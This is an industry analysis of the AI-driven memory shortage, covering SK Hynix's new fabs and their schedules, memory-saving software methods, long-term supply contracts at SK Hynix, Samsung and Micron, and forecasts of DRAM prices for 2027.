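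Cloud providers are finding it harder to raise their budgets. DRAMeXchange notes that some already have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more than their business brings in. They can borrow for a time, and they may decide that falling behind in AI would cost them more. But memory prices this high make a cut in AI spending more likely.

### Have software savings reduced demand?

Researchers have found many ways to run the same model with less memory, and high prices give operators a strong reason to use them. One is Google's TurboQuant, which the SK Hynix prospectus lists as a risk to demand. Most of these methods target the KV cache because it grows with every token.

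| Method | How it works | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Parts of the model share keys and values | The cache still grows with the context |
| Quantization | Stores each number in fewer bits | The cache still grows with the context |
| Eviction | Throws away older parts of the context | Less accurate on long tasks |
| Sparse attention | Reads only part of the cache at each step | The cache stays the same size |
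| Offloading | Moves the cache to server DRAM or a solid-state drive | Needs more of the other chips |

Llama 3 70B already uses grouped-query attention, with 8 sets of keys and values instead of 64, which cuts its cache to an eighth of the size. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the cache to a quarter of that. But these are one-time reductions, and the cache still grows in direct proportion to the length of the context, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* points out. *Lachesis* comes to the same conclusion about compression, and the 29-fold difference it reports between agents and chatbots would more than cancel an eightfold saving.

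Researchers who propose a new way to manage memory have an incentive to describe the problem as serious, but the market gives some independent evidence that it is. Micron expects the industry to ship more than twice as many bits of DRAM and NAND flash to data centers in 2026 as in 2024, and prices have risen steeply over the same period. If software had reduced total demand by much, buyers would not have had to pay so much for a growing supply.

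These methods may have slowed the growth in demand, but they may also have sped it up, because software that needs less memory makes long tasks cheaper to run, and people then run more of them. TrendForce estimated in May that heavy users of AI agents were consuming up to four times as many tokens as before. If operators keep the extra tokens in memory, a fourfold increase cancels out the entire saving from reducing 16 bits to 4.

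## What is SK Hynix doing to add supply, and when will it arrive?

SK Hynix plans new plants at four sites, three in South Korea and one in the United States. By late 2026, only one of its new fabs, M15X in Cheongju, had begun processing wafers. The next, at Yongin, south of Seoul, should deliver its first mass-produced wafers in the last quarter of 2027, too late to ease the shortage much in the year Kwak expects to be the worst.

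### Why a new fab takes years

On 7 August 2026, SK Hynix's board approved a second fab at Yongin and M17, a NAND flash fab at Cheongju. Work on M17 will start in February 2027, five months before work on the Yongin fab. M17 will stand near existing fabs, where land, power and water are already in place, according to *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju* (Song, 2026). A fab needs a lot of electricity and water, so on a new site the utilities take up much of the early work. At Yongin they include a wastewater plant, underground water tanks and a central building for cooling and other services.

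The existing site saves preparation time but barely shortens construction. Based on the dates in The Investor, M17 needs 22 months from the start of construction to its first clean room, compared with 23 for the second Yongin fab.

The equipment installed in a finished clean room includes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. Deliveries can take over a year, so SK hynix tries to reserve its delivery slots early.

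Engineers then install and adjust the machines, run trial wafers and work to improve the yield. A flaw in one of the masks that carry the circuit patterns can spoil a large share of the chips. Such problems are more likely when a fab introduces a new manufacturing process. Each plant also needs skilled staff, and SK Hynix will open several within a few years.

SK Hynix will open the first clean room at Yongin in February 2027, and the first mass-produced wafers will follow eight to ten months later. *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026) gives the two dates separately because some people had confused them. Morningstar, for instance, expected one of the company's two main projects to come online in the first half of 2027, which fits the clean room opening but not the first chips for sale.

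SK Hynix also has fabs in Wuxi and Dalian in China, but expanding them depends on US approval. At the end of 2025, the US government withdrew the company's standing permission to ship American equipment there. SK Hynix now has to submit its equipment needs for approval every year. It has a license for 2026, but annual approval makes it hard to plan a fab expansion that takes several years.

### The new fabs

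The table lists the fabs first and then the packaging plants, which don't increase the number of memory bits produced. Costs are in trillions of won (10 trillion won is roughly $7 billion), except for Indiana.

| Project | Type | Cost | First clean room | First output | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | DRAM fab | Over 20 | October 2025 | 2026 | Increasing production |
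| Y1, Yongin | DRAM fab | 31, without machinery | February 2027 | Q4 2027 | First phase 86% complete |
| M17, Cheongju | NAND flash fab | 19.1 approved, 80 planned | December 2028 | First half of 2029 | Construction starts February 2027 |
| Y2, Yongin | DRAM fab | 35.2 approved | June 2029 | 2029 at the earliest | Construction starts July 2027 |
| Third and fourth Yongin fabs | Fabs | Part of 600 for the whole site | No date | No date | Completion planned by 2033 |
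| Southwest Korea | Fabs | 400 | No date | No date | Site not yet announced |
| P&T7, Cheongju | Packaging plant | 19–20 | No date | After completion at the end of 2027 | Under construction |
| West Lafayette, Indiana | Packaging plant | Over $4 billion | October 2028 | Second half of 2029 | Construction began August 2026 |

In 2024, SK hynix decided to build M15X, an extension of its Cheongju site, to add capacity for HBM and other new DRAM before Yongin was ready. It opened the clean room in October 2025, a month before it planned to finish construction. The company began putting wafers into production in the first quarter of 2026 and is raising the volume gradually.

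Yongin is much larger. Its first fab, Y1, will have two buildings with six clean rooms in total. SK hynix announced in February 2026 that the first clean room would open in February 2027 instead of May, and that it would build the other five by the end of 2030. To fit so much onto the site, the company is stacking three production floors, as Han (2026) describes in *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*.

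The February date looks realistic. By early November 2026 the frame of the first phase was complete, and the wastewater plant and water tanks were more than 99% finished. SK Hynix began the second phase in April 2026 and plans to complete it in June 2028. By November it had finished the foundation piles and was putting up the frame.

In June 2026, SK Hynix moved its target for completing all four Yongin fabs from the original 2045 to 2033. The company warned that even the faster schedule would not meet projected demand for AI memory, according to *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026).

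The Yongin acceleration was part of a plan to spend 1,100 trillion won, about $710 billion, over the coming decades. The plan assigned 600 trillion to Yongin, 100 trillion to Cheongju and 400 trillion to a new cluster in the southwest. According to Song (2026), in *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won*, SK Hynix wanted the southwest for its large tracts of land and its potential for new power and water supplies, but had not yet settled the exact location with national and local authorities. Even if the site were ready, Chey's estimate of four to five years for new wafer capacity would put the cluster's first output in 2031 or later.

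SK Hynix has approved less than a tenth of the planned spending, about 104 trillion won for Y1, Y2, M17 and P&T7 combined.

### The packaging plants

SK Hynix plans to finish building P&T7, its advanced packaging hub in Cheongju, by the end of 2027. TrendForce's *SK hynix Unveils KRW 100T Cheongju Investment* (2026) puts the cost at 20 trillion won, while Digital Today reports 19 trillion. P&T7 will matter most from 2028, when Yongin's first DRAM wafers become available for stacking.

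Kwak attended the groundbreaking of an SK Hynix packaging plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, on 27 August 2026. The site is in a Purdue University research park, and SK Hynix will also develop packaging methods with the university. The plant will not make DRAM, although news reports often call it the "Indiana fab". SK Hynix will ship HBM wafers from South Korea, then package and test them in Indiana for American customers, as Seong (2026) reports in *Kwak No-jeong*. If DRAM wafers are the bottleneck, the plant will move some of the work to the United States without increasing memory supply.

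The Indiana packaging plant is also a year behind its original schedule. In 2024, Purdue University's *SK hynix announces semiconductor advanced packaging investment in Purdue Research Park* gave the second half of 2028 as the start of mass production. Evertiq's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion packaging facility in Indiana* (2026) reports that at the groundbreaking, SK Hynix expected the clean room by October 2028 and mass production in the second half of 2029. The company was bringing its Korean fabs forward at the same time.

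### More bits from the fabs it already has

SK Hynix can also add supply by shrinking the circuits it makes in its existing fabs. This is usually faster than building a new fab, but the chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said on the 28 October 2026 earnings call that finer processes were increasingly limited as a way to raise output (정 and 황, 2026, *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*). He added that the new plants were needed for process changes and more valuable products as well as additional volume.

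SK Hynix can still fit more data on each NAND flash chip by stacking more layers of cells. It has been moving production from 176 layers to 238 and then 321. All else equal, a 321-layer chip would hold 35% more data than a 238-layer chip of the same area. This helps explain why the company can wait until 2029 for its next NAND fab.

S&P Global reports that SK Hynix expected to ship about 10% more DRAM bits in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. M15X was the only new fab in operation at the time, so some of the increase probably came from older lines or from stock. SK Hynix cannot count on those sources for 10% growth every quarter.

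### What can help in 2027, and what comes later

SK Hynix does not break its expansion down by year, but two outside estimates give a rough sense of scale. The Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Cluster Investment to Expand to 600 Trillion Won* describes Y1 as equivalent to six M15X lines. Morningstar analyst Yu expects Y1 to add about 60% to SK Hynix's mid-2026 capacity by 2030. Together, these imply that M15X, or each of Y1's six clean rooms, would equal roughly 10% of mid-2026 capacity.

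M15X is SK Hynix's main addition for 2027. If the fab went from empty to full between one year and the next, the company would have 10% more wafers, but the real gain in 2027 will be smaller because the fab has been producing since 2026. The gain in bits will be smaller still because M15X is largely for HBM, which needs three wafers to produce as many bits as one wafer of conventional DRAM. Even the full 10% would add only as many bits as a 3% increase in conventional production.

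Yongin will add very little supply in 2027. If its first clean room starts delivering wafers in October and rises steadily to a third of its full output by the end of December, which would be quick, it will average a sixth of full output over the quarter. Full output is 10% of the company's current capacity, so that average is 1.7% of current capacity for the quarter, or 0.4% over the whole year.

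New buildings can supply only a small part of the extra AI memory that Chey says customers requested for 2027. Most of any increase has to come from finer processes, better yields and wafers diverted from conventional DRAM. For SK Hynix, the construction dates therefore support what Kwak said about supply in 2027, but we can't tell from them how much of the requested memory customers will actually need.

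In 2028 the first Yongin clean room can fill up, adding roughly 10% to capacity, and P&T7 can begin packaging. More clean rooms in Y1's first building could open that year, but each will take most of a year to start producing. The second phase, due for completion in June 2028, is unlikely to deliver many wafers before 2029.

Most of the new supply arrives in 2029 and 2030. M17 should start making NAND flash in the first half of 2029, and Y1's remaining clean rooms should be filling up. Y2's first clean room opens in June 2029. If it takes as long to equip as Y1, its first mass-produced wafers will come between February and April 2030. Yu's figure of 60% by 2030 may be slightly early, since SK Hynix will be spending on Y1's clean rooms until December 2030 and the last of them may not be full by then.

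These dates will hold only if nothing goes wrong. The company has beaten its schedule for M15X and the first Yongin clean room but has missed its schedule for Indiana. It also warns of late government approvals, cost overruns and trouble with equipment suppliers.

### Who pays for the expansion

SK Hynix plans capital spending of at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. The company had raised its 2026 plan by early August. It paid 7.7 trillion won for plant and equipment in the first quarter, so it would have to average almost 11 trillion over each of the other three quarters to reach 40 trillion.

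The increase in capital spending is large, but revenue has grown much faster. Capital spending was 28% of revenue in 2025. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 236 trillion won, so capital spending of 40 trillion won would be less than 17% of revenue for the full year. SK Hynix does not appear to be spending everything it can to end the shortage. Some of the restraint may be deliberate, but the company also cannot install more machines until it has more clean rooms to put them in.

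Edaily reports that SK Hynix assigned all the money from the New York listing, about 40 trillion won, to capital spending on the first phase of Yongin, P&T7 and equipment such as EUV machines. But the American prospectus says the money is for "general corporate purposes, including capital expenditures", which would allow other uses.

The money SK Hynix raised in its New York listing does not quite cover Y1's buildings and P&T7, which the company budgets at about 50 trillion won together, before any machinery for Y1. But SK Hynix hardly needed the listing to build them. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 83.3 trillion won, twice what the listing raised, and in October it announced plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. More money would do little to bring the 2027 supply forward. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix files to raise up to $29 billion* noted before the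 sale that the new capacity would not come online until 2027 at the earliest.

### Two separate plans to double capacity

SK Hynix aims to double its own wafer capacity within five years. Yang and Li report that the South Korean government also wants to double the country's memory capacity within five years. The government's target includes Samsung's capacity but would exclude anything SK Hynix adds in China or elsewhere abroad, so either target could be met without the other.

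SK Hynix's target of doubling capacity by mid-2031 is demanding but possible on the announced dates. M15X and Y1 would bring capacity to about 170% of its mid-2026 level. Y2 and M17 would have to supply most of the remaining 30 percentage points, and both are still due to be adding equipment around mid-2031.

The research firm Omdia, which Song cites in his August article, expects demand for both DRAM and NAND flash to grow by an average of 19% a year from 2025 to 2030, reaching 2.4 times its 2025 level. Doubling the number of wafers would meet that demand if each wafer also yielded about 19% more bits by 2030, or less than 4% more each year. Finer processes could probably achieve that, although a further shift to HBM would reduce the number of bits per wafer.

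SK Hynix bases its plan on a much steeper forecast, in which investment in AI data centers rises roughly sevenfold, from $466 billion in 2025 to about $3.4 trillion in 2030. The forecast is in dollars rather than bits of memory, so higher prices could account for part of the rise.

The government is helping mainly by removing obstacles. It has already raised the floor-area limit for companies in strategic industries to as much as 1.4 times the normal maximum, which allowed SK Hynix to plan larger clean rooms at Yongin. In November 2026 it announced that it would speed up building approvals and infrastructure so that new fabs could open at least two years early. *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years* (Wang, 2026) puts the private investment the government wants to support at 1,600 trillion won.

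Half of that sum is for the southwest, where SK Hynix and Samsung have each promised 400 trillion won. President Lee Jae Myung joined the chairmen of both companies to announce the investment in June. AP's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (2026) reports that the investment also serves his government's aim of spreading industry beyond the Seoul area. That aim is reasonable, but the southwest is not the quickest place to add memory. Cheongju has utilities ready for its next fab, and Yongin has nearly finished those for Y2, while in the southwest the companies will have to start with the site. Faster approvals may shorten the wait, but fabs there cannot produce memory in time for 2027 or 2028.

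### A fab abroad

Kwak told Reuters on 10 July that the United States, Japan and Southeast Asia were all candidates for a future fab if they met his conditions on land, utilities, staff and cost. The US government has been urging the company to make wafers in the United States as well as package them.

Seven weeks later, in Indiana, Kwak said that "no location has been finalized or narrowed down yet". *There Are No Signs of a Memory Downturn* (Lee, 2026) reports that he was open to any region with enough water, power, land and support. The company has not announced a site since. By Chey's rule of thumb, a foreign fab begun in 2027 would probably start producing in 2031 or 2032, so the choice of country won't affect memory supply this decade.

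### What if the fabs open into a downturn?

Yang and Li report that the size of the government's program has made some investors worry that the two Korean companies will be more exposed if the market turns down. Earlier gluts justify the concern, and most of the capacity SK Hynix is now building will arrive in 2029 and 2030. Nobody can be confident about AI spending that far ahead.

Kim Woo-hyun said on the October earnings call that SK Hynix will put up the buildings early, open the clean rooms in stages and bring in machinery as demand requires. If orders weaken, it can leave a clean room empty. The June plan also ties the pace of spending to long-term supply contracts.

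The budgets suggest that this flexibility is real. The four Yongin fabs are budgeted at 600 trillion won, an average of 150 trillion each, and Y1's buildings and clean rooms cost 31 trillion, about a fifth of that average. The board has approved 19.1 trillion of the 80 trillion won planned for M17, about a quarter. Most of the remainder is presumably for machinery that SK Hynix has not yet ordered. If demand fell short, an empty building would still be an expensive mistake, but it would cost SK Hynix much less than a fully equipped fab with no customers.

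Building in stages can keep SK Hynix from adding to a glut for years, but the company could still install a year or two of capacity it turns out not to need, because it has to order equipment early. If a machine takes a year to arrive and a clean room needs another eight to ten months before it delivers wafers, SK Hynix has to commit almost two years ahead. The 2022 slump came with far less warning than that.

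Kwak also said in Indiana that he expected a future downturn to bring slower or flat growth rather than a sharp fall, though he added that it was difficult to predict beyond that. He argued that memory used to be a standard product that every maker turned out in competition with the rest, so nobody could forecast demand well. Joint design work on HBM, he said, now makes demand easier to predict.

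Early cooperation gives SK Hynix better information about its customers' plans, but they can still change those plans. The argument also applies mainly to HBM, while M17 will make NAND flash and much of SK Hynix's DRAM is still a standard product. If a customer cancels an order for customized memory in a slump, SK Hynix may struggle to sell the chips to anyone else because they were designed for that customer's processor.

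## Do long-term contracts show that the shortage will last?

In July, Kwak treated his customers' willingness to sign long-term agreements as a sign that the shortage would persist. SK Hynix said on its 28 October 2026 earnings call that its agreements with 14 major customers covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

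### What a buyer signs

Micron has published the most detail about its contracts, which it calls strategic customer agreements. It had signed 16 by late June 2026, according to Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). Four were with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and the rest with smaller companies in the car industry. The automotive agreements generally run for three years and the others for five, from 2026 to the end of 2030. One of the few publicly known buyers is General Motors, whose deal covers memory and storage for its vehicles, according to AutoTechInsight's *Micron signs long-term memory supply agreement with General Motors* (2026).

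Each agreement sets a volume for every year. The contracts are "take-or-pay", so the customer must pay for the full volume even if it no longer wants the chips. The two sides negotiate the price each quarter according to the market, but in the largest agreements it must stay between a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling for existing products is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Newer products, such as the next generation of HBM, can cost more. A few agreements have a fixed price or no price limits.

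Micron has not published the floor price, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Micron says the floor would give it a gross margin well above that of its best quarter in any past cycle, which was in the low 60s in percentage terms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*). In the quarter to May 2026, its gross margin was 84.9%, so its costs were about 15% of the price. If costs stayed the same, the price could fall by 60% before the margin dropped to 62%.

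The contracts' minimum revenue suggests a somewhat higher price floor. Fourteen of the agreements guarantee Micron about $100 billion over their remaining term, or roughly $22 billion a year. All 16 agreements together cover about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND flash, which would bring in about $38 billion a year at the prices and volumes of the May quarter. The floor is therefore probably between 40 and 60% of the mid-2026 price, so the contracts guarantee sales but still allow prices to halve.

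Customers also pay in advance. Micron expects $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. S&P Global reports that the deposits are unrestricted, so Micron can use the money. It will return the cash over time, mostly in the second half of the contract term.

Micron (2026) told analysts on a follow-up call that its long-term agreements "cannot be canceled" and that customers must pay for the agreed volume even if they want to withdraw. According to Lichtenberg, a customer that withdraws also loses its deposit.

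SK Hynix's agreements look similar, but the company has disclosed less about them. They usually last five years, and some customers want longer ones (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). The price follows the market within a range agreed with each customer, and deposits help ensure that customers order what they planned to buy. SK Hynix did not give the price range or the size of the deposits. Even so, these terms are stricter than those of the ordinary sales described in its prospectus, which key customers can delay or cancel.

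### How much memory the agreements cover

Samsung had signed long-term agreements with 10 large customers by late October and was negotiating with 10 more. It aims to have such agreements cover 60 to 70% of its 2030 capacity, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*.

| | SK Hynix (October 2026) | Samsung (October 2026) | Micron (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 14 customers | 10 customers | 16 agreements |
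| Usual length | 5 years | Several years | 5 years, or 3 for cars |
| Coverage so far | Over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity | No figure | About 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND flash volume, 2026–2030 |
| Goal | A similar share in later years | 60–70% of 2030 capacity | About half of revenue or more |
| Advance payment | Deposits, amount not disclosed | No figure | $22 billion, including letters of credit |

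The percentages are not directly comparable because some are shares of capacity and others are shares of volume or revenue. Micron's revenue goal, for example, depends on prices as well as on how many chips it sells.

SK Hynix also made a much broader claim in October, that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. This claim counted demand still under discussion. Management told analysts that those talks were based on customers' specific purchase plans and were very likely to lead to sales (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

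But SK Hynix also plans to keep the capacity outside its agreements flexible so that it can respond to the market, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*. The company can hardly have firm buyers for all its output if nearly half of that output is flexible, so "sold out" must mean that it expects to sell everything but has binding contracts for only part of it.

### Both sides are buying insurance

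A company that spends billions on a data center loses a lot if the memory doesn't arrive. It may sensibly reserve five years' supply even if it thinks a long shortage is only fairly likely, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. A signed agreement therefore shows that the buyer considers the risk worth paying to avoid, but not how likely the buyer thinks a shortage is.

The contracts also protect the sellers. If Micron were certain that prices would keep climbing until 2030, it would have little reason to cap them at the level of mid-2026. It accepted the cap in return for guaranteed volumes and a price floor, which are valuable mainly if the market weakens. Lichtenberg reports that the largest customers had pushed for the caps, so bargaining power also played a part, and the capped price is not much of a sacrifice because it gives Micron a margin of around 85%. Still,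 the contracts suggest that Micron takes the possibility of a downturn seriously.

The buyers' fear is also partly based on what sellers tell them. In the second quarter of 2026, the big memory makers began giving customers preliminary guidance on how much they could supply in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Micron said on its follow-up call that it spent much of its negotiations explaining to customers that it could not offer more. The makers know their own factory plans best, so the guidance may well be accurate. But when Kwak cites customers' expectations to support his own, he is partly citing his industry's forecast.

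The agreements are most informative about the next two years. SK Hynix's coverage figure stops at 2028, and even its "sold out" claim stops at 2029, while Kwak's longer forecast extends beyond 2030. Samsung's figure for 2030 is a target. Micron's agreements reserve memory for 2030, but chips could still be plentiful and cheap that year, in which case customers would pay the floor price.

Long-term contracts also help to end the shortage, because buyers' deposits and promises to buy make it easier for memory makers to build more capacity. Micron says its agreements make it more confident about investing in new capacity, and SK Hynix ties the pace of its spending to long-term contracts. The contracts have this effect even if buyers have reserved memory for 2029 and 2030 because they expect a shortage.

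### Are buyers ordering more than they need?

A server maker that needs 100 units of memory and expects to receive 60% of whatever it orders has a reason to order 167. It may also place the same order with two suppliers and take whichever delivery comes first. Each supplier then sees strong demand that partly disappears once chips are easy to get.

TrendForce found that US cloud providers' stocks of DRAM grew in the second quarter of 2026 because a shortage of server processors was slowing the assembly of their machines. The providers still kept increasing their purchases because they expected memory to be scarce in 2027. TrendForce estimated that the supply of server memory modules would grow by 15 to 20% that year, much more slowly than shipments of server processors.

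The cloud providers may use all of those chips once the processors arrive. But any memory they store in 2026 reduces what they have to buy in 2027, so stockpiling makes the shortage worse in 2026 and a little milder the year after.

Similarly, buyers were restocking solid-state drives for PCs in March 2026, even though PC demand had not recovered, because they feared that servers would take all the available capacity, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026).

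The demand for HBM is harder to attribute to over-ordering. SK Hynix said in October that customers were requesting more than twice as much as it could supply, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Even if every customer had asked for 50% more than it needed, real demand would still exceed supply by more than a third. Customers could not easily go elsewhere, because Samsung had also sold all its HBM for 2027 and was still receiving requests for more, as reported in 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. However, the two companies may have counted some of the same demand.

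Some HBM customers are also moving from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones. SK Hynix says they want to spread the same amount of memory across more AI processors. If so, this is better evidence of scarcity than any order, because a customer with more HBM than it needed would have little reason to change its designs.

Take-or-pay terms discourage inflated orders, since the buyer has to pay for whatever it reserves. Micron also says its agreements cover less memory than customers wanted. But a cloud provider may still overestimate how much AI computing it will sell. It would then have to keep accepting memory it can't use, while the maker's sales looked healthy. Lichtenberg warns that long-term contracts can hide a build-up of inventory in this way.

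### When buyers wanted out

Long-term agreements (LTAs) in earlier memory cycles gave sellers little protection against falling prices. They covered volume, but buyers and sellers could renegotiate the price every quarter, according to the anonymous wiki page *ltas and prepayments*. Micron still negotiates prices quarterly, but now usually above a floor. Micron (2026) described the new contracts in March as "different from prior LTAs" because they include specific commitments over several years.

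Buyers in other parts of the chip industry have also struggled to meet stricter contracts. During the 2021 shortage, customers of GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips to other firms' designs, signed agreements to buy minimum volumes, some with prepayments. By 2023, many of these customers had more chips than they could sell. GlobalFoundries renegotiated volumes with some and collected payments from others that had not bought their minimum.

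A dispute over polysilicon, the purified silicon used in both solar cells and chip wafers, went much further. In the 2000s a subsidiary of the German solar company SolarWorld signed take-or-pay contracts with Hemlock Semiconductor of Michigan at prices fixed years ahead. The market price then collapsed, and the subsidiary stopped buying. Hemlock sued, and in 2016 a US court awarded it almost $800 million. The subsidiary could not afford to pay, and SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year.

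The biggest cloud providers are far richer than SolarWorld was, so a memory maker would have a better chance of collecting from them. They have also paid deposits. Micron's $18 billion in cash equals 18% of the minimum revenue it has disclosed, which is enough to make a customer hesitate to leave. A customer that left an HBM contract would also lose a product it had spent months testing and fitting to its processor. Kwak argues more broadly that customized memory will make the whole industry's booms and busts milder.

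For these reasons, buyers are much less likely to abandon their agreements than in the past. Renegotiation is more plausible. A memory maker that forced a cloud provider to take unwanted chips would risk losing its next contract, so the two might agree on later deliveries or a longer term instead. The maker would keep its customer, but some of the demand it had counted on for 2027 or 2028 would move to a later year.

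### Who pays when large buyers have a price cap

Agreements with price caps protect the buyers who have them, and other buyers bear most of any further increase. TrendForce expected server DRAM contract prices to rise by 13 to 18% in the third quarter of 2026. It expected the increases to fall mainly on customers without agreements, because several US cloud providers already had agreements that limited increases. Cloud providers would also pay more for memory beyond their agreed volumes.

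Suppose half of all memory is already at its price ceiling and the average price rises by 15%. If both halves started at the same price, the other half has to rise by 30%.

Long-term contracts also concentrate the physical shortage on buyers without them. If makers produce 100 units and have promised 50 to customers with contracts, 50 remain for everyone else. The table shows what happens when those other buyers want slightly more or less than 50.

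| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Supply left for other buyers | 50 | 50 |
| Other buyers' demand | 55 | 45 |
| Sufficiency ratio, whole market | −5% | +5% |
| Sufficiency ratio, other buyers | −9% | +11% |

A modest shortage is nearly twice as severe for buyers without contracts. If demand weakens, the surplus also builds up in their part of the market, where prices may fall sharply while contract customers still take full deliveries.

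PC makers were already in the weaker position in the spring of 2026. Memory makers cut shipments to them, and PC makers that received only a small part of their orders had to buy the rest at higher prices from memory makers or module makers. Module makers, which assemble chips into memory modules, depend on the same leftover supply. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as memory makers sign more long-term agreements.

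Samsung said in October that phone, car and network equipment makers have responded by seeking their own agreements. As more of them get agreements, fewer chips remain for the rest, who then face more pressure to sign. A smaller company may not be able to promise five years of purchases or pay a large deposit, however much memory it needs.

Purchases outside the agreements are also the easiest for customers to cut, as Chinese cloud providers have done. Prices for these purchases can therefore fall well before any trouble appears in the large contracts.

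## Will 2027 be the worst memory shortage on record?

The gap between DRAM supply and demand may well be wider in 2027 than it has been in at least fifteen years. But prices rose much faster in 2026 than forecasters expect them to rise in 2027, and NAND flash is heading for a surplus. Kwak did not distinguish between DRAM and NAND in his forecast.

### What "worst" could mean

Kwak most likely meant that the gap between supply and demand would be the largest on record. People may also judge a shortage by how high prices get, how fast they rise, or how many buyers cannot get chips at all. These measures can peak in different years. Prices tend to rise fastest when buyers first discover that memory is scarce, and they reach their highest level later.

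TrendForce expects the DRAM shortage to grow from the 1 to 2% it estimated for 2026, but DRAMeXchange gives no figure for 2027. An invented example shows how quickly the sufficiency ratio can move. Suppose buyers want 100 units of DRAM in 2026 and makers supply 98.5, a ratio of −1.5%. If supply then grows by 20% and demand by 25%, makers supply 118.2 units in 2027 and buyers want 125:

(118.2 − 125) ÷ 125 = −5.4%

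The gap more than triples even though makers produce a fifth more memory. If demand grew by 22% instead, the ratio would be −3.1%, and at 18% there would be a tiny surplus. An error of a few percentage points in the demand forecast can therefore make the difference between predicting a record shortage and predicting a balanced market in 2027.

Demand also depends on price. If each 10% price rise reduced demand by 1%, closing the 5.4% gap would take between five and six such rises, or about 70% in total. If long-term agreements stop makers from charging that much, demand will continue to exceed supply.

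The same scarcity can thus produce a smaller gap when prices are higher. Many of the agreements that cap prices took effect in 2026, and they may make the measured gap in 2027 wider than in earlier shortages, when makers could charge as much as buyers would pay.

### Earlier shortages

There were severe DRAM shortages in 1988, the mid-1990s and 2017–18. The 1988 shortage came after Japanese makers held back output following a trade agreement with the United States. Most American makers had already left the business. In the mid-1990s, PC makers were putting more memory in each machine, partly to run Windows 95. In 2017–18, the extra demand came from smartphones and cloud data centers. Prices fell sharply after each shortage.

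There is little data for comparing the earlier shortages with 2027. TrendForce is a little over 25 years old, so it did not exist during the first two. Goldman Sachs wrote in November that 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to 张 (2026), in *“强劲的2027、审慎的2028”：高盛大幅下调三星电子、SK海力士目标价*. That period includes the 2017–18 shortage but neither of the older ones, so Goldman's comparison can't support Kwak's claim that the shortage will be the worst "in the industry's history".

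Price levels are a poor way to compare shortages decades apart. A megabyte of DRAM cost more than $100 in 1988 and three cents in late November 2026, based on a spot price of about $60 for a 2-gigabyte DDR5 chip. Memory makers have cut the cost of a bit so much since 1988 that only the price change over a year or two indicates scarcity.

The best long-run comparison is how fast prices rose. DRAM prices rose by 53 to 58% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Earlier quarterly increases peaked at around 35%, according to TrendForce's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* (2026), which doesn't date those peaks.

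### The price path from late 2025

The table combines TrendForce's figures for contract prices. The figures for the first half of 2026, reported by Evertiq, cover server DRAM, and the later ones cover conventional DRAM as a whole. The third-quarter figure is the forecast in TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports the figures after that, from a presentation in Seoul on 18 November. The last column uses the midpoint of each range.

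| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Price (Q3 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +53–58% | 156 |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | 304 |
| Q2 2026 | +53–58% | 473 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | 546 |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | 614 |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | 660 |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | 697 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 714 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 732 |

Prices nearly quadrupled during 2026. Four consecutive quarters at the old peak quarterly increase of 35% would have multiplied them by only 3.3. The increases forecast for 2027 compound to between 8% and 31% over the year, so conventional DRAM prices may rise less in all of 2027 than they did in that earlier record quarter. Counterpoint expects smaller increases than TrendForce through the first quarter, and stable prices from about midyear.

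Buyers will still pay much more in 2027 than in 2026, because most of the 2026 increase came partway through the year. If prices stopped rising at the end of 2026, conventional DRAM would cost about 25% more on average in 2027. If prices followed TrendForce's path, it would cost about 45% more. Goldman's forecast of a 32% rise lies between the two.

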